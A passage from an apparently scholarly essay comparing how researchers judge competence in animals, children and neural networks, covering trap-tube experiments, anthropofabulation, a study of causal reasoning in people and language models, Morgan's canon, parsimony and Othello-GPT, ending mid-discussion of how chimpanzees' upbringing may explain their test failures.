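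The way language models chunk digits was a similar excuse for their trouble with long sums, and it correctly predicted that chunking from the right would help. It can be tested further on a model that chunks digits in threes from the left. Six-digit numbers split the same way from either end, but seven-digit numbers don't, so the model should add two six-digit numbers well when the answer has six digits and worse when it has seven. If it did equally badly on both, chunking would be a poor excuse.

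The arithmetic example dates from 2024 and mostly no longer applies, since a model that can run code, like those in the ConceptARC tests, can use a program to do the sum. Other problems of format remain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests of false belief, which ask what someone will do when they are mistaken about a situation. A base model, trained only to predict text, may be unable to answer in the required format but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different endings of the story. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials that models don't.

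However, someone who can excuse every failure has a claim that no test can touch. Suppose a competent subject faces a two-choice test and runs into some obstacle with probability $h$. If it does, it guesses, and otherwise it chooses correctly. A subject without the competence always guesses. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{competent})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{guessing})}=2-h\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{guessing})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{competent})}=\frac{1}{h}$$

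If obstacles are rare ($h=0.1$), a failure counts against competence by 10 to 1 and a pass counts for it by 1.9 to 1. If they are common ($h=0.9$), both ratios fall to about 1.1 to 1. So if we excuse failures by assuming that obstacles are common, successes also give us almost no evidence of competence.

A failure can be excused only if the obstacle blamed for it can be detected without looking at the failed test. The animal or model should also have trouble on other tasks that contain the obstacle but don't need the competence being tested, as with dogs and visible moves. It should succeed once somebody removes the obstacle without giving away the answer.

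The chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky is an example of a failure that persisted after researchers removed a possible excuse for it. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. If so, they should do much better with sign language. Researchers had Nim raised among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but his vocabulary stayed far smaller than that of children with similar experience, and he never acquired the grammar. Firestone thinks this makes it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. Nim was only one ape, and his teaching might have been at fault, but anyone who argues this would have to say what kind of teaching would work.

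By the same standard, anyone who says chimpanzees failed Civelek and colleagues' sound task because they lacked the right training needs an experiment in which chimpanzees get that training and succeed.

### Human adults on the trap tube

Researchers can also check what a failure means by giving the test to subjects whose competence nobody doubts. The inverted trap tube test relied on the assumption that anyone who understood the trap would stop caring which end to push from once the trap was harmless. In 2005 Francisco Silva, Dana Page and Kathleen Silva of the University of Redlands tested this assumption on students.

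Ten students used a wooden rod to push chocolates out of plastic tubes. The tubes had no trap, one trap or two, and the traps either worked or pointed harmlessly upwards. When a working trap made one end the right choice, the students chose it in all 50 trials. When the traps were harmless and the chocolate was nearer one end, they pushed from the end farther from the chocolate in 36 of 40 trials. Povinelli's chimpanzee Megan had done the same in 39 of 40 trials with her tube inverted, and Reaux and Povinelli took this as a sign that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

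The results with real tubes don't quite show that humans also avoid a harmless trap, though people often cite this experiment as evidence that they do. In a repeat of the task, 24 other students saw diagrams instead of handling real tubes. Subtracting the trials with harmless traps from the published totals gives the figures for tubes with no trap.

| Chocolate nearer one end | Pushed from the farther end, real tubes | Pushed from the farther end, diagrams |
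|---|---|---|
| No trap | 16 of 20 | 44 of 48 |
| Harmless trap or traps | 36 of 40 | 88 of 96 |

The students preferred the farther end about as strongly when there was nothing to avoid as when there was. They probably chose it just because pushing from there gives the chocolate a shorter way out. When the chocolate sat in the middle of a real tube with harmless traps, they chose each end equally often.

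In a third experiment, people did avoid a harmless trap. Nineteen students looked at diagrams of a trap table with two rakes and a hole in the wrong place to catch the food. Either rake would have worked, but 15 students in one layout and 16 in the other chose the side without the hole. They avoided the hole because they understood what holes do, and mostly explained that their choice made them less likely to lose the food.

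Povinelli's chimpanzees had shown no clear preference in the same layouts. A cat that the Redlands team was training at the time showed none either. It had learned to avoid a working trap almost perfectly, but it chose both sides equally often once the hole was harmless. If indifference showed understanding, the cat would have understood the table better than the students did, which is a further reason to discount the New Caledonian crows' indifference to the inverted tube.

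The inverted tube is now very weak evidence about Megan. A subject that follows a distance rule always pushes from the farther end, and students who understood the trap did so 90 per cent of the time. Pushing from that end therefore favours the rule over understanding by only 1.1 to 1. Forty trials don't add much, because a person who prefers the short way out will probably prefer it every time.

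However, the students' results don't show that the capuchin that solved the original trap tube understood it. Visalberghi and Limongelli also gave her a tube with the trap off centre, where pushing from the end farther from the food could lose it. She kept pushing from that end and solved this version only 20 per cent of the time. The students never faced such a layout, because whenever their trap worked, either the end farther from the chocolate was the right one or the chocolate was in the middle. They would surely have solved it, but their behaviour gives no reason to doubt this better control. Two chimpanzees did solve a tube with an off-centre trap, one after a single mistake and the other with three errors in 30 trials.

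The experimenter gave the students another advantage by telling them what to do and warning them that some problems had several solutions. Results also depend on which humans take the test. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning from other's mistakes?*, found that the trap tube was difficult for three- and four-year-old children as well as for young chimpanzees. Neither group benefited from watching someone make mistakes before succeeding.

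### Anthropofabulation

The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the wider problem of judging a nonhuman's performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* traces it to two habits, treating the distinctively human way of doing something as the only real way and believing flattering stories about how rationally we think. For example, researchers have compared children tested on a caregiver's lap with chimpanzees tested by strangers behind Plexiglas. That difference seems trivial only if you assume that human reasoning doesn't depend on such support.

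In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, Buckner (2021) applies the idea to neural networks. Critics say networks need far more training than people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained on more than 100 million games, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000, a ratio of at least 2,000 to 1. In the earlier draft, Buckner replies that critics undercount human experience. At 10 to 12 images a second, a child gets 6,000 to 7,200 views of a new toy in ten minutes, though this might seem like one example. He thinks the brain's later replay of those memories could raise the number to tens of thousands. This count is generous, because successive views of one toy are nearly identical, and a child learns less from them than from the same number of pictures of different toys.

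Some images look meaningless to people, but networks confidently label them as, say, an armadillo. Image classifiers have to pick a label from a fixed list, whereas a person can say that the picture shows nothing. When Zhou and Firestone (2019) made people choose from a list too, they could guess the networks' labels with high accuracy. So at least part of the apparent difference in perception between people and networks came from the format of the answer.

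The 2021 article deliberately leaves open whether networks can learn causes rather than correlations, though Buckner expects the same bias to affect that debate. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) extends the idea to grammar, where a critic might demand near-perfect accuracy from a network while ignoring people's slips. According to the paper, a fair comparison can either discount slips on both sides, if the networks' mistakes also come from incidental limits, or count them on both sides under matched conditions.

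*Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a critic's commentary on Buckner's later book *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, describes tests that people pass and networks fail, though it doesn't discuss anthropofabulation by name. In one test, which involved comparing the separate panels of images such as comics and posters, people made no mistakes, while the best model averaged about 72 per cent. In another, researchers trained the image model CLIP on scenes containing only a few blocks, and it scored zero on new combinations of relations such as "cube behind sphere". The commentary also objects that a network can't explain how people learn if its builders keep adjusting the training data until it succeeds.

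These results date from 2023 and 2024, so they are a poor guide to current models. But they do answer the charge that models are held to an inflated human standard, because people took the same tests and passed. Networks can be overrated too. Bowers et al. argue that marketing hype and disagreement over how to compare networks with people have contributed to many unjustified claims that the two are similar.

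### Everyday causes, for people and 46 language models

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) compared causal reasoning in people and language models. They wrote 433 short scenarios in 11 categories and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one scenario, soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the reader chooses whether the soup gets "warmer" or "colder". The task was to identify an event's outcome in some scenarios and its cause in others.

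People were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 87 per cent and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90. People scored 92 per cent when an action had its usual effect on an object's state and 79 per cent when a similar action left the object unaffected. They were generally right that a wagon moves if Ali pushes it from outside, but systematically wrong about what happens if Ali pushes while sitting in it. That question is about force, the concept that Povinelli thinks people have and chimpanzees may lack.

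The same scenarios were difficult for many models. Google's Gemma-4-12b matched people best. Across the 22 combinations of category and question type, its preference for the right answer correlated with human accuracy at 0.89. Agreement on individual scenarios was more moderate.

Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group the same questions twice, and participants were about 3.8 times as likely to get a question wrong the second time if they had got it wrong the first time. (The paper gives the size of this group as 70 in one place and 49 in another.) Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers.

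The researchers then looked for the source of the agreement inside the models. They examined attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, which the paper also calls neurons. For each scenario they wrote three variants that changed the right answer, such as "South of" for "North of", and three that changed only irrelevant content, such as "mountain" for "painting". While a model processed the original, they replaced one head's activations $h$ with its activations $h'$ from a variant, and measured

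$$\Delta=\mathrm{LD}(p)-\mathrm{LD}(p\mid h\leftarrow h')$$

Here $p$ is the original scenario and $\mathrm{LD}$ is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. A head was abstraction-sensitive if the answer-changing variants had more effect than the irrelevant ones, and content-sensitive if they had less.

When Studdiford and Lupyan switched off the most content-sensitive attention heads, the model's agreement with people quickly fell. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads lowered agreement less than switching off heads at random. These results held across 15 models. They conclude that language models generalise in humanlike ways "because they are pattern matching, rather than in spite of it", and that people's everyday causal reasoning also relies heavily on matching patterns.

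### Testing the conclusion

The behavioural results are strong evidence that irrelevant details affect both people and models. In a follow-up, 79 per cent of people said that coffee on the table would get colder when Ali turned on the stove, but fewer than 1 per cent said the same about stew. People applying one abstract rule about stoves and tables would have given similar answers for both.

The evidence from inside the models is weaker. The follow-up scenarios came in sets that differed only in an irrelevant word, so any differences in difficulty within a set had to come from content. An attention head that ignored content could not have reproduced those differences, even if it was important for reasoning. Content-sensitive heads were therefore almost certain to matter more for matching people on these scenarios.

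Switching off content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy. Those heads tend to sit in earlier layers, and even a system with a perfect model of how liquids spill has to identify which objects a sentence mentions. Switching them off may have lowered agreement with people simply by preventing the models from processing the scenario. A fairer control would compare sets of heads whose removal reduces accuracy equally, and test which set's removal lowers agreement more.

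One of the paper's explanations also conflicts with its data. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people don't think in terms of north and south. People did find compass directions harder with nearby objects than with distant ones (58 per cent correct against 64). By the same logic, "in front of" and "behind" should be easier with nearby objects, and they say in their discussion that this was so. But in their results, these terms were also harder with nearby objects (67 per cent against 75).

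The models whose internals the researchers examined were also not the best reasoners. Gemma-4-12b, the closest match to people, was only 61 per cent accurate. The most accurate models matched human errors less well, and the researchers couldn't examine those models' internals. The researchers suggest that these models do better because training taught them abstractions suited to the task, not because their representations are more abstract overall. That may be right, but the experiments don't test it.

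Lower agreement doesn't prove that the best models reason differently either, because a model that makes few mistakes can't make many of the same ones as people. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model like o3, tended to write out more reasoning on scenarios that people got wrong. Some of the same problems seem to have been hard for it, though it got more of them right than people did. R1 might begin with similar associations and then correct them, but it could also write more because a question is ambiguous.

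Ambiguity may also explain some of the human errors. The instructions asked people for "the most likely word/phrase" to fill the blank, which sounds like a question about how a story continues. Writers don't usually mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may assume that the stew will be heated. Someone who read the question this way would make the same choice twice and could defend it. The experimenters could easily test this explanation by warning people that some events in the stories are irrelevant, then asking directly about the temperature of the stew. If the errors disappeared, that would mean the wording was to blame, and if they persisted, the case for pattern matching would be much stronger.

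### Shared errors and the human standard

When a language model makes the same mistake as people, that isn't enough to credit it with reasoning like a person. Language models learn from text that people wrote, including which mistaken continuations people find natural, so they could reproduce human errors whether or not they arrive at them in the same way. It would be more surprising if a crow made the same errors as students at the trap table, because a crow can't have learned them from human text.

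The errors don't show that people lack causal models either, because people can have a competence and use it only when they stop to think. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who gets a question about north and south wrong can see the mistake on reflection. They didn't measure how often this happens, and the written justifications suggest that people don't always do it unprompted.

Human errors make a model's failure weaker evidence that it lacks humanlike competence. People fail these scenarios 29 per cent of the time, and a guesser would fail half of them, so a typical failure favours guessing over humanlike competence by only about 1.7 to 1. On the stew question, nearly everyone who understands stoves gives the wrong answer, so a model's wrong answer is no evidence that it lacks that understanding.

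None of this makes the answer right. A test of whether a system has a causal model has to score answers against what happens to the stew, so it should not penalise GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 for agreeing less with people who get it wrong. Human scores help show whether a test measures what its designers intended, and a question that 99 per cent of adults fail needs rewriting before anyone uses it to judge a network.

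## Parsimony, and whether there are only two options

When two explanations of an animal's behaviour have survived every test so far, researchers tend to prefer the simpler one. Comparative psychologists usually justify this with Morgan's canon. The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan gave the best-known version in 1894, writing that "in no case may we interpret an action" as the product of a "higher psychical faculty" if it could be the product of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale".

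People also appeal to parsimony when they discuss neural networks. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) first concede that the most parsimonious explanation of language models' abilities is that they understand nothing and only match statistical patterns, then argue that this explanation is wrong. But it isn't obvious that this explanation is the simplest, or that simplicity would be a reason to believe it.

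### What Morgan meant

Many psychologists have treated the canon as a version of Ockham's razor, the principle that we shouldn't assume more things than we need. *Lloyd Morgan's Canon* (Thomas, 1998) traces this reading through decades of textbooks and argues that it is a mistake. Morgan himself warned that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth".

Morgan was answering the objection that his canon would make people miss the simplest explanation. If a dog opens a gate, it may seem simpler to say that the dog reasoned about the latch than to describe a long history of accidents and gradual learning. Morgan agreed that explanations based on reasoning often seem simpler, and thought this was why people naively accepted them. An earthquake would likewise be a simpler explanation of the Grand Canyon than ages of erosion by a river.

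Morgan used "higher" and "lower" to mean places in a hierarchy of psychological processes that had evolved one from another. He started with the lower ones because he thought there was already good evidence that animals had them. We can attribute a noble or a base motive to a neighbour because we know that people have both kinds, but with an animal we are still trying to find out whether it has the higher faculty at all. Morgan concluded that animals probably don't reason, but he said he thought so because the evidence was insufficient, and that better evidence could change his mind.

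There is an important difference between not assuming that an animal has a faculty and concluding that it lacks one. The article on Ockham's razor in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls these the razor of silence and the razor of denial. Let $A$ be the claim that a chimpanzee has first-order representations and $B$ the claim that it also has a concept of force. Then

$$P(A)\ge P(A\text{ and }B)$$

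whatever the evidence, so someone who asserts only $A$ always takes the smaller risk. Someone who denies $B$ has to compare $P(A\text{ and }B)$ with $P(A\text{ and not }B)$, and the inequality doesn't show which of those is larger. If $A$ is certain and $B$ has a probability of 0.6, silence about $B$ is still safe, but denying it is more likely wrong than right.

According to the same article, Morgan meant his canon as a razor of denial. But some of his words sound more like a razor of silence, such as his remark that we are bound "not to assume the existence of these higher faculties" without good reasons. The distinction also matters for Povinelli, because his Asymmetric Dependency Problem, the argument that a first-order animal could pass all the usual tests, supports only silence. Penn and colleagues make the stronger claim that animals lack higher-order concepts. This is a denial, so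 it needs evidence that animals fail tasks they should pass if they had such concepts.

### A guard against bias, or a bias of its own

One defence of the canon is that people see human qualities in animals too readily, and a stricter standard for humanlike explanations corrects this error. This defence has little to do with simplicity, and it isn't clearly Morgan's view, because he believed that we can understand other minds only by analogy with our own. He also admired George Romanes, although later writers took the canon to be aimed at Romanes's anecdotes about clever animals.

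A correction for bias is only useful if it roughly matches the bias. A researcher who always demands extra evidence for the richer explanation may overcorrect, and some philosophers, including Buckner, have argued that Morgan's canon holds research back. People can also be biased against the richer explanation, as when they explain away a language model's successes but take its failures at face value.

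Thomas describes a case in which evidence, rather than parsimony, can decide between two explanations. In an oddity task, an animal sees several objects and must choose the one that differs from the rest. It may have the concept of oddity, or it may have learned a general strategy of using the result of the first trial with new objects to choose correctly on the next. One could call the second explanation simpler because it needs three memory components instead of four, but Thomas thinks it is more efficient to look at the first trial, on which only an animal with the concept should do better than chance. In an experiment, he and Noble found good evidence for the strategy but not for the concept.

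So when two explanations make different predictions, researchers don't need to prefer the lower one by default. The canon matters most when the predictions are the same or nobody has tested the difference, and in those cases it needs a justification other than the results.

### Parsimony and background knowledge

The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that appeals to parsimony, when they are sound, usually depend on assumptions about the subject at hand. The Encyclopedia's article on the razor gives an example from child development. At around 18 months, children begin to sort objects into categories and ask for the names of everything. At about the same age, they start to find hidden objects and use the word "gone". A single cause for all four changes, such as better memory, would be the most economical explanation. But the changes are correlated within each pair and not between the pairs,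 which makes one general cause unlikely and two more specific causes a better fit.

The article on Morgan's canon in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests using the canon in the same limited way. If researchers know that a species can learn by association, they have a good reason to rule out association as an explanation for its behavior before claiming that it understands causes. The reason comes from what they know about the species, not from a general rule that simple explanations are true.

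Without such knowledge, it can be hard even to agree on which explanation is simpler. Voudouris's *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization* lists nine definitions of simplicity that comparative psychologists have used. For example, a process may count as simpler because it is more widespread, evolved earlier, uses less energy, has fewer parts or needs less experience. These definitions can conflict. Associative learning is widespread but may need a lot of experience, while a richer process might get the same result with much less.

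For example, after two sightings of Atlantic puffins that seemed to scratch themselves with sticks, Fayet and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the birds were using the sticks as tools. Farrar thought it simpler to suppose that a puffin had scratched itself by accident while playing with a stick, since other water birds play with objects. Others replied that puffins already choose materials and handle them precisely when they build nests, so tool use would require little new. Both sides could claim the simpler explanation. To make progress, they would need to know how often puffins play with sticks and whether the birds choose sticks that are good for scratching.

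Even the claim that associative learning is widespread may be partly circular. The philosopher Irina Meketa points out that researchers have often attributed it to a species because they preferred it to other explanations that fitted the evidence equally well. Its apparent frequency then can't justify that preference. If we treat "simpler" as shorthand for "more plausible given what we know", we can at least check what we know, but parsimony is no longer a separate reason to prefer an explanation.

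A different kind of parsimony favours the richer explanation. Tomasello and Call argued that one could explain each experiment on chimpanzees' social understanding by a separate rule about behaviour, but that this would leave a patchwork, whereas a single ability to understand others would explain them all. The reply is that the single ability may be more complex than any of the rules. Statisticians have a way to make such trade-offs. Akaike's criterion scores a model by

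$$\mathrm{AIC}=2k-2\ln L$$

where $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $L$ is the probability that the best-fitting version of the model gives to the data. Lower scores are better, so an additional parameter is worthwhile only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. This gives sceptics a reason not to add a new rule for every new result. However, both sides would have to write down their models before anyone could calculate the scores, and they rarely do.

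### Simplicity as a way to think of rivals

Voudouris proposes a more modest role for simplicity, in which it helps researchers come up with hypotheses but gives them no reason to choose one over another. He compares it with an economist's assumption of a perfectly competitive market, which is false but useful for building models. Asking what simpler process could produce a behaviour can suggest a rival hypothesis that nobody had considered, even if "simpler" has no sound definition.

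Rival explanations can be hard to think of. It took years for anyone to suggest that the container was distracting the dogs in the hidden-food tests. Voudouris also argues that looking for simpler rivals narrows the search, because there is usually a simplest possible process, such as a fixed innate response, but no obvious limit to how complex a process could be. In a 2025 survey of 220 comparative psychologists, around half found Morgan's canon or the distinction between associative and cognitive processes (or both) useful for designing control experiments.

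Povinelli's seven-step method fits this proposal well. Its last step, deleting the higher-order concept from an explanation, produces a rival that must make correct predictions like any other hypothesis. But generating hypotheses can't be completely separate from choosing between them. If researchers look only for simpler rivals, humanlike explanations will face many more rivals than simpler ones will. Voudouris recommends using different ideas of simplicity, along with other strategies, which should reduce this problem.

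### Shared ancestry

Evolutionary biologists prefer explanations that require fewer evolutionary changes. All living birds have wings, so it is simpler to suppose that their common ancestor had wings than that wings evolved separately many times. In 1991, Frans de Waal used similar reasoning about minds. Humans and chimpanzees both comfort their young. Humans do so because they feel empathy, so perhaps the common ancestor felt empathy and chimpanzees do too.

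The same argument applies to weight. Suppose people and chimpanzees both choose heavy hammers for hard nuts, as their common ancestor did, and people do so because they have a concept of weight. If chimpanzees do it for the same reason, both species inherited the mechanism unchanged. If they do it for another reason, the mechanism has changed in at least one lineage since the two separated. The first hypothesis requires fewer evolutionary changes, although it credits chimpanzees with more cognitive processes. Sober pointed out in 2005 that Morgan's canon and evolutionary parsimony can therefore support opposite conclusions.

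A weak point in the argument is its assumption about people. If people choose a hammer using only the first-order representations that Povinelli thinks both species have, the argument supports only a shared first-order system. It also makes a hypothesis more plausible without showing that it is probably true, because evolution sometimes removes an ability, as it did with flight in the Galápagos cormorant, and sometimes produces the same one more than once. Crows are so distantly related to humans that any resemblance in how they use tools could easily have evolved separately.

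Networks share no ancestor with people from which they could have inherited a way of thinking about causes. A language model's answers may resemble ours because it learned from human writing, but it can copy the results of our thinking without copying the process. Something like the evolutionary argument does work between networks. If developers further train two copies of the same base model, and both keep an ability that the base model had, it is reasonable to suspect that they use the same mechanism. That doesn't show whether the mechanism resembles anything in a human or an ape.

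### What "simpler" could mean for a network

In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues distinguish two kinds of parsimony in scientific models. A model can be parsimonious because it has few meaningful parts, or because it could fit only a narrow range of results. The two usually go together, but not always. A lookup table that lists the right response to every input has only one kind of part, yet someone could fill it in to fit any results. It would also be enormous. If ten moves were legal at every turn in Othello, a table would need ten billion entries for ten-move histories alone.

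The number of parameters can't settle whether a network has a world model, though it is an obvious measure of the network's simplicity. Engineers fix the number before training starts, so Othello-GPT has the same number of parameters whether it tracks the board or relies on shortcuts. A large number of parameters also doesn't necessarily lead to poor predictions. Dubova and colleagues review cases in which models with more parameters than data points do surprisingly well.

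A second measure is the length of the shortest description, in bits. Each of the 64 squares on an Othello board is black, white or empty, so a position needs at most

$$64\log_2 3\approx 101\text{ bits}$$

A game of 60 moves, each to one of 60 squares, needs up to

$$60\log_2 60\approx 354\text{ bits}$$

On this crude count, the board is the shorter record. Using more of the rules shortens both. Nobody can play on the same square twice, which reduces the history to about 272 bits, and every square on a full board holds one of two colours, which reduces the position to 64 bits. After $n$ moves, both records must include which squares the players have used. The history must also give the order of the moves, which takes $\log_2 n!$ bits, and the board must also give the colours of the discs, which takes $n+4$ bits. The board is therefore the shorter record from the seventh move onwards.

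However, a transformer doesn't have to save space in this way, because the list of moves stays available in its input. It does have to store its rules. A network that tracks the board needs rules for working out the position and finding the legal moves, while another might go directly from the list of moves to a good guess. Suppose a programmer could write the rules of Othello in 1,000 characters, or 8,000 bits. That is far more than it takes to record a single game. But if knowing the legal moves saved one bit per move in predicting a game, the rules would save 60 bits a game. The total saving would match the 8,000 bits after about 133 games, and one version of Othello-GPT was trained on 20 million.

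So tracking the board can easily be the more compact option over the whole of training. But description length depends on the language used. A program can apply one rule for flipping discs to every square in turn, but Othello-GPT can't update the board move by move, and some of its rules cover only one part of the board. A procedure that is short in a programming language may be long when written in a network's parameters, while a collection of local rules may be relatively short.

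The third measure is how much a network has to learn from examples, which roughly matches defining simplicity as needing little experience. This measure may favour shortcuts. In very tall Connect-4, for example, random moves are nearly always legal, so a network gains almost nothing by learning to count discs. The three measures can therefore give different results for the same network, and someone who calls heuristics the simpler explanation has to say which measure they mean.

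### What training favours

If training tended to produce the shortest solution, these calculations would help to predict what a network learns. Some evidence that it does comes from "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then quite suddenly begins to do well on new ones. Beckmann and Queloz report that the network's complexity usually falls during this change, according to estimates of its description length and other measures. The number of parameters stays the same, which is another reason not to rely on it as a measure of complexity.

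Grokking shows that training can replace memorised examples with a shorter, more general solution. The change of solution and the drop in length happen together, so grokking doesn't show that the network changed because the new solution was shorter. Engineers can also explicitly penalise complexity during training, which is called regularisation, but what the network then learns may depend on which kind of complexity they penalise.

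The shortest solution may not be a world model anyway. Beckmann and Queloz repeat Nanda and colleagues' suggestion that Othello-GPT uses shortcuts late in a game because they then take less computation than working out the board. If so, the same tendency towards simplicity could favour working out the board in the middle of a game and a shortcut at the end. That tendency would then be a poor guide to what any particular network has learned, and researchers would still have to look inside it.

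### Camps instead of models

People who argue about parsimony usually assume there are two explanations to compare. Povinelli's False Contrast Models Problem arises when experimenters compare broad schools of thought, such as behaviourism and higher-order thinking, instead of particular models of what an animal does. They then compare higher-order thinking, with no account of the perceptions it depends on, to a form of "associative learning" too vague to predict anything definite.

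His example is a 2004 study by Call and colleagues, who tested whether chimpanzees understand a person's goals. The chimpanzees reacted differently depending on how the person failed to give them food. Call and colleagues argued that experience alone could explain this only if the chimpanzees had separately learned what to expect in each of five conditions, some of which were probably new to them. They concluded that the chimpanzees were working out the person's goal, not just reacting to superficial cues. But a chimpanzee might have general first-order categories for how people behave around food, which could cover all five conditions without including any idea of a goal.

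Povinelli admits that he contributed to the problem. In their 1996 work on seeing, he and Timothy Eddy called their two hypotheses "behavioristic" and "mentalistic", although the first allowed chimpanzees to have plenty of mental states. He regrets the labels, which he thinks encouraged others to treat his view as a kind of behaviourism.

A milder version of the same complaint applies to his own preferred contrast. "First-order representations" describes a large family of possible models, which can fit almost any result until someone specifies which categories a chimpanzee has and how it combines them. By Dubova and colleagues' second standard, a hypothesis this flexible is not parsimonious, even though it involves fewer kinds of representation.

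Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023) give an example of rival explanations specified in detail. Jays and other members of the crow family hide food and later return for it, apparently remembering what they hid and where. Some psychologists think the birds relive past events, while others think learned associations are enough to explain this behavior. Brea and colleagues wrote a computer model for each view. Both models represent hunger and which food is where, but they differ in how the bird decides where to hide food. In one, the bird stores memories of earlier visits, including how hungry it was and what it found, and compares its present situation with them. In the other, finding food at a place makes the bird more likely to hide food there again, and finding none makes it less likely.

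Both models explained the results of 28 experiments, so none of those experiments had distinguished between the two explanations. Nobody could have established this by arguing about whether jays are clever. Because the models are programs, researchers can also run them on proposed experiments and look for one where their predictions differ.

In AI, people usually debate whether models do "mere pattern matching" or have "genuine understanding". Research on Othello-GPT made more progress when people asked narrower questions, such as how the network encodes discs and whether changing that encoding changes its moves. Researchers can answer those questions without first settling the broader debate.

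### Two graded alternatives

Describing degrees of ability is another way to avoid choosing between two camps. One account of animal causal cognition, which builds on ideas from the philosophers James Woodward and Kim Sterelny, places each species in a three-dimensional space.

The first dimension is which sources the animal can learn about causes from: its own actions, the actions of others, and events that happen without anyone's involvement. New Caledonian crows learn well from their own actions and apparently from natural events such as a breeze, but show no ability to imitate other crows.

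The second is integration, or how well the animal combines different pieces of causal information. In one experiment, two-year-old children learned that one event predicted another but didn't use this to cause the second event themselves.

The third is explicitness, which here means how flexibly the animal can use what it knows. The piping plover's knowledge of predators is well integrated but not very explicit. The bird uses a lot of information to decide whether another animal is a predator, but then it can only perform a fixed display in which it pretends to have a broken wing.

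Beckmann and Queloz offer tiers instead of dimensions. In their first tier, conceptual understanding, a network connects different descriptions of a thing to one internal feature. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

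In the second tier, state-of-the-world understanding, the network connects such features into facts and may update those facts as the world changes. In the third, principled understanding, it stops relying on separate facts and finds a compact procedure that unifies them. Beckmann and Queloz expect simple heuristics to remain alongside the higher tiers, so they ask which mechanism a network uses for a given task rather than which tier the whole network belongs to.

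Both accounts can describe mixed results that fit neither camp well. Each was designed for one kind of subject, but we can also try it on the other.

| | Crows that solved the trap tube and table but failed when one of two holes had a base | Othello-GPT, which uses an encoding of the board but sometimes finds legal moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Three dimensions | Learned by acting; carried knowledge of holes to a new apparatus; limited explicitness, since they couldn't adjust when a hole became safe | Learned only from records of play; combines information about many squares; explicitness largely untested, since it only predicts moves |
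| Tiers | Something like a concept of a hole, but no sign of a principle about why things fall | State-of-the-world understanding that changes with each move, alongside shortcuts; principled understanding not shown |

These descriptions are more informative than "understands" or "doesn't understand", and they also suggest which test to try next. The crows would get a task in which they have to drop food through a hole to get it, as in two of the rooks' designs. Othello-GPT would be tested on the rare late positions where a shortcut and the board give different answers.

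### Does grading postpone the question?

A critic could reply that this only delays the argument. Two researchers might agree on a crow's position in all three dimensions and still disagree about whether it has any idea of gravity. Povinelli asks about a particular kind of representation, which an animal either has or lacks. A crow could learn from every source, combine what it learned and use it flexibly, while representing only things it can see and feel. The graded account deliberately leaves aside what counts as real understanding, so it is more useful for contrast (a) than for contrast (b).

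Scoring the dimensions is another unsolved problem. The first dimension has three parts, the second has two and the third has three, and the suggested score for each dimension is the average of its parts. An animal that learned only from its own actions and from watching others would score two-thirds for sources, and so would one that learned only from others and from natural events. Telling them apart requires the eight separate scores, and nobody has yet worked out how to convert results from different experiments into any of those scores.

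Supporters of the account have a partial answer. If enough species had scores, we could see whether humans were far from all the others or at one end of a continuous spread. A large gap would suggest "causal understanding" refers to something distinctive, while a continuous spread would suggest the phrase adds little. But extinct human relatives, whose abilities nobody can test, may have filled the gap. The result would also depend on which abilities researchers chose to score. If no dimension measured the use of unobservable causes, a human specialisation in this would be hard to see.

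The tiers bear more directly on the question, because the third one requires a single principle behind many facts. That requirement is closer to Povinelli's idea of force, though a network could learn a compact procedure that has nothing to do with hidden causes. Also, a network credited with a tier may still use heuristics at any moment, and unless we can predict when it will, we can't tell from its tier how it will behave in a new situation.

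Grades are useful if they yield such predictions. For example, if explicitness is a real property of how an animal represents causes, animals that score highly on one test of it should also do well on others, such as using a trap they had learned to avoid. Under the account itself, they might not. If they didn't, the score would only summarize past tests, and researchers would do better to compare specified models of each task.

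## What a system's learning history can show

Any model of how an animal or a network solves a task has to include what it knew beforehand, because a problem that is new to one subject may be familiar to another. A crow may never have seen a trap tube, while a language model may have read many descriptions of trap tubes, each with the right answer.

### Seven chimpanzees raised without adults

Critics of *Folk Physics for Apes* often blame the chimpanzees' upbringing for their failures. Boesch (2020), in *Mothers, Environment, and Ontogeny Affect Cognition*, points out that five of the seven were hand-reared orphans and that the other two lost their mothers' care after the first year. A wild chimpanzee stays with its mother until it is about ten. Boesch concludes that we can't generalize from the experiments to the whole species. Buckner, in *In Search of Balance*, a review of Povinelli's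 2012 book *World Without Weight*, adds that the chimpanzees had no adults to learn from. The laboratory also fed them at the end of each day whether or not they had succeeded.

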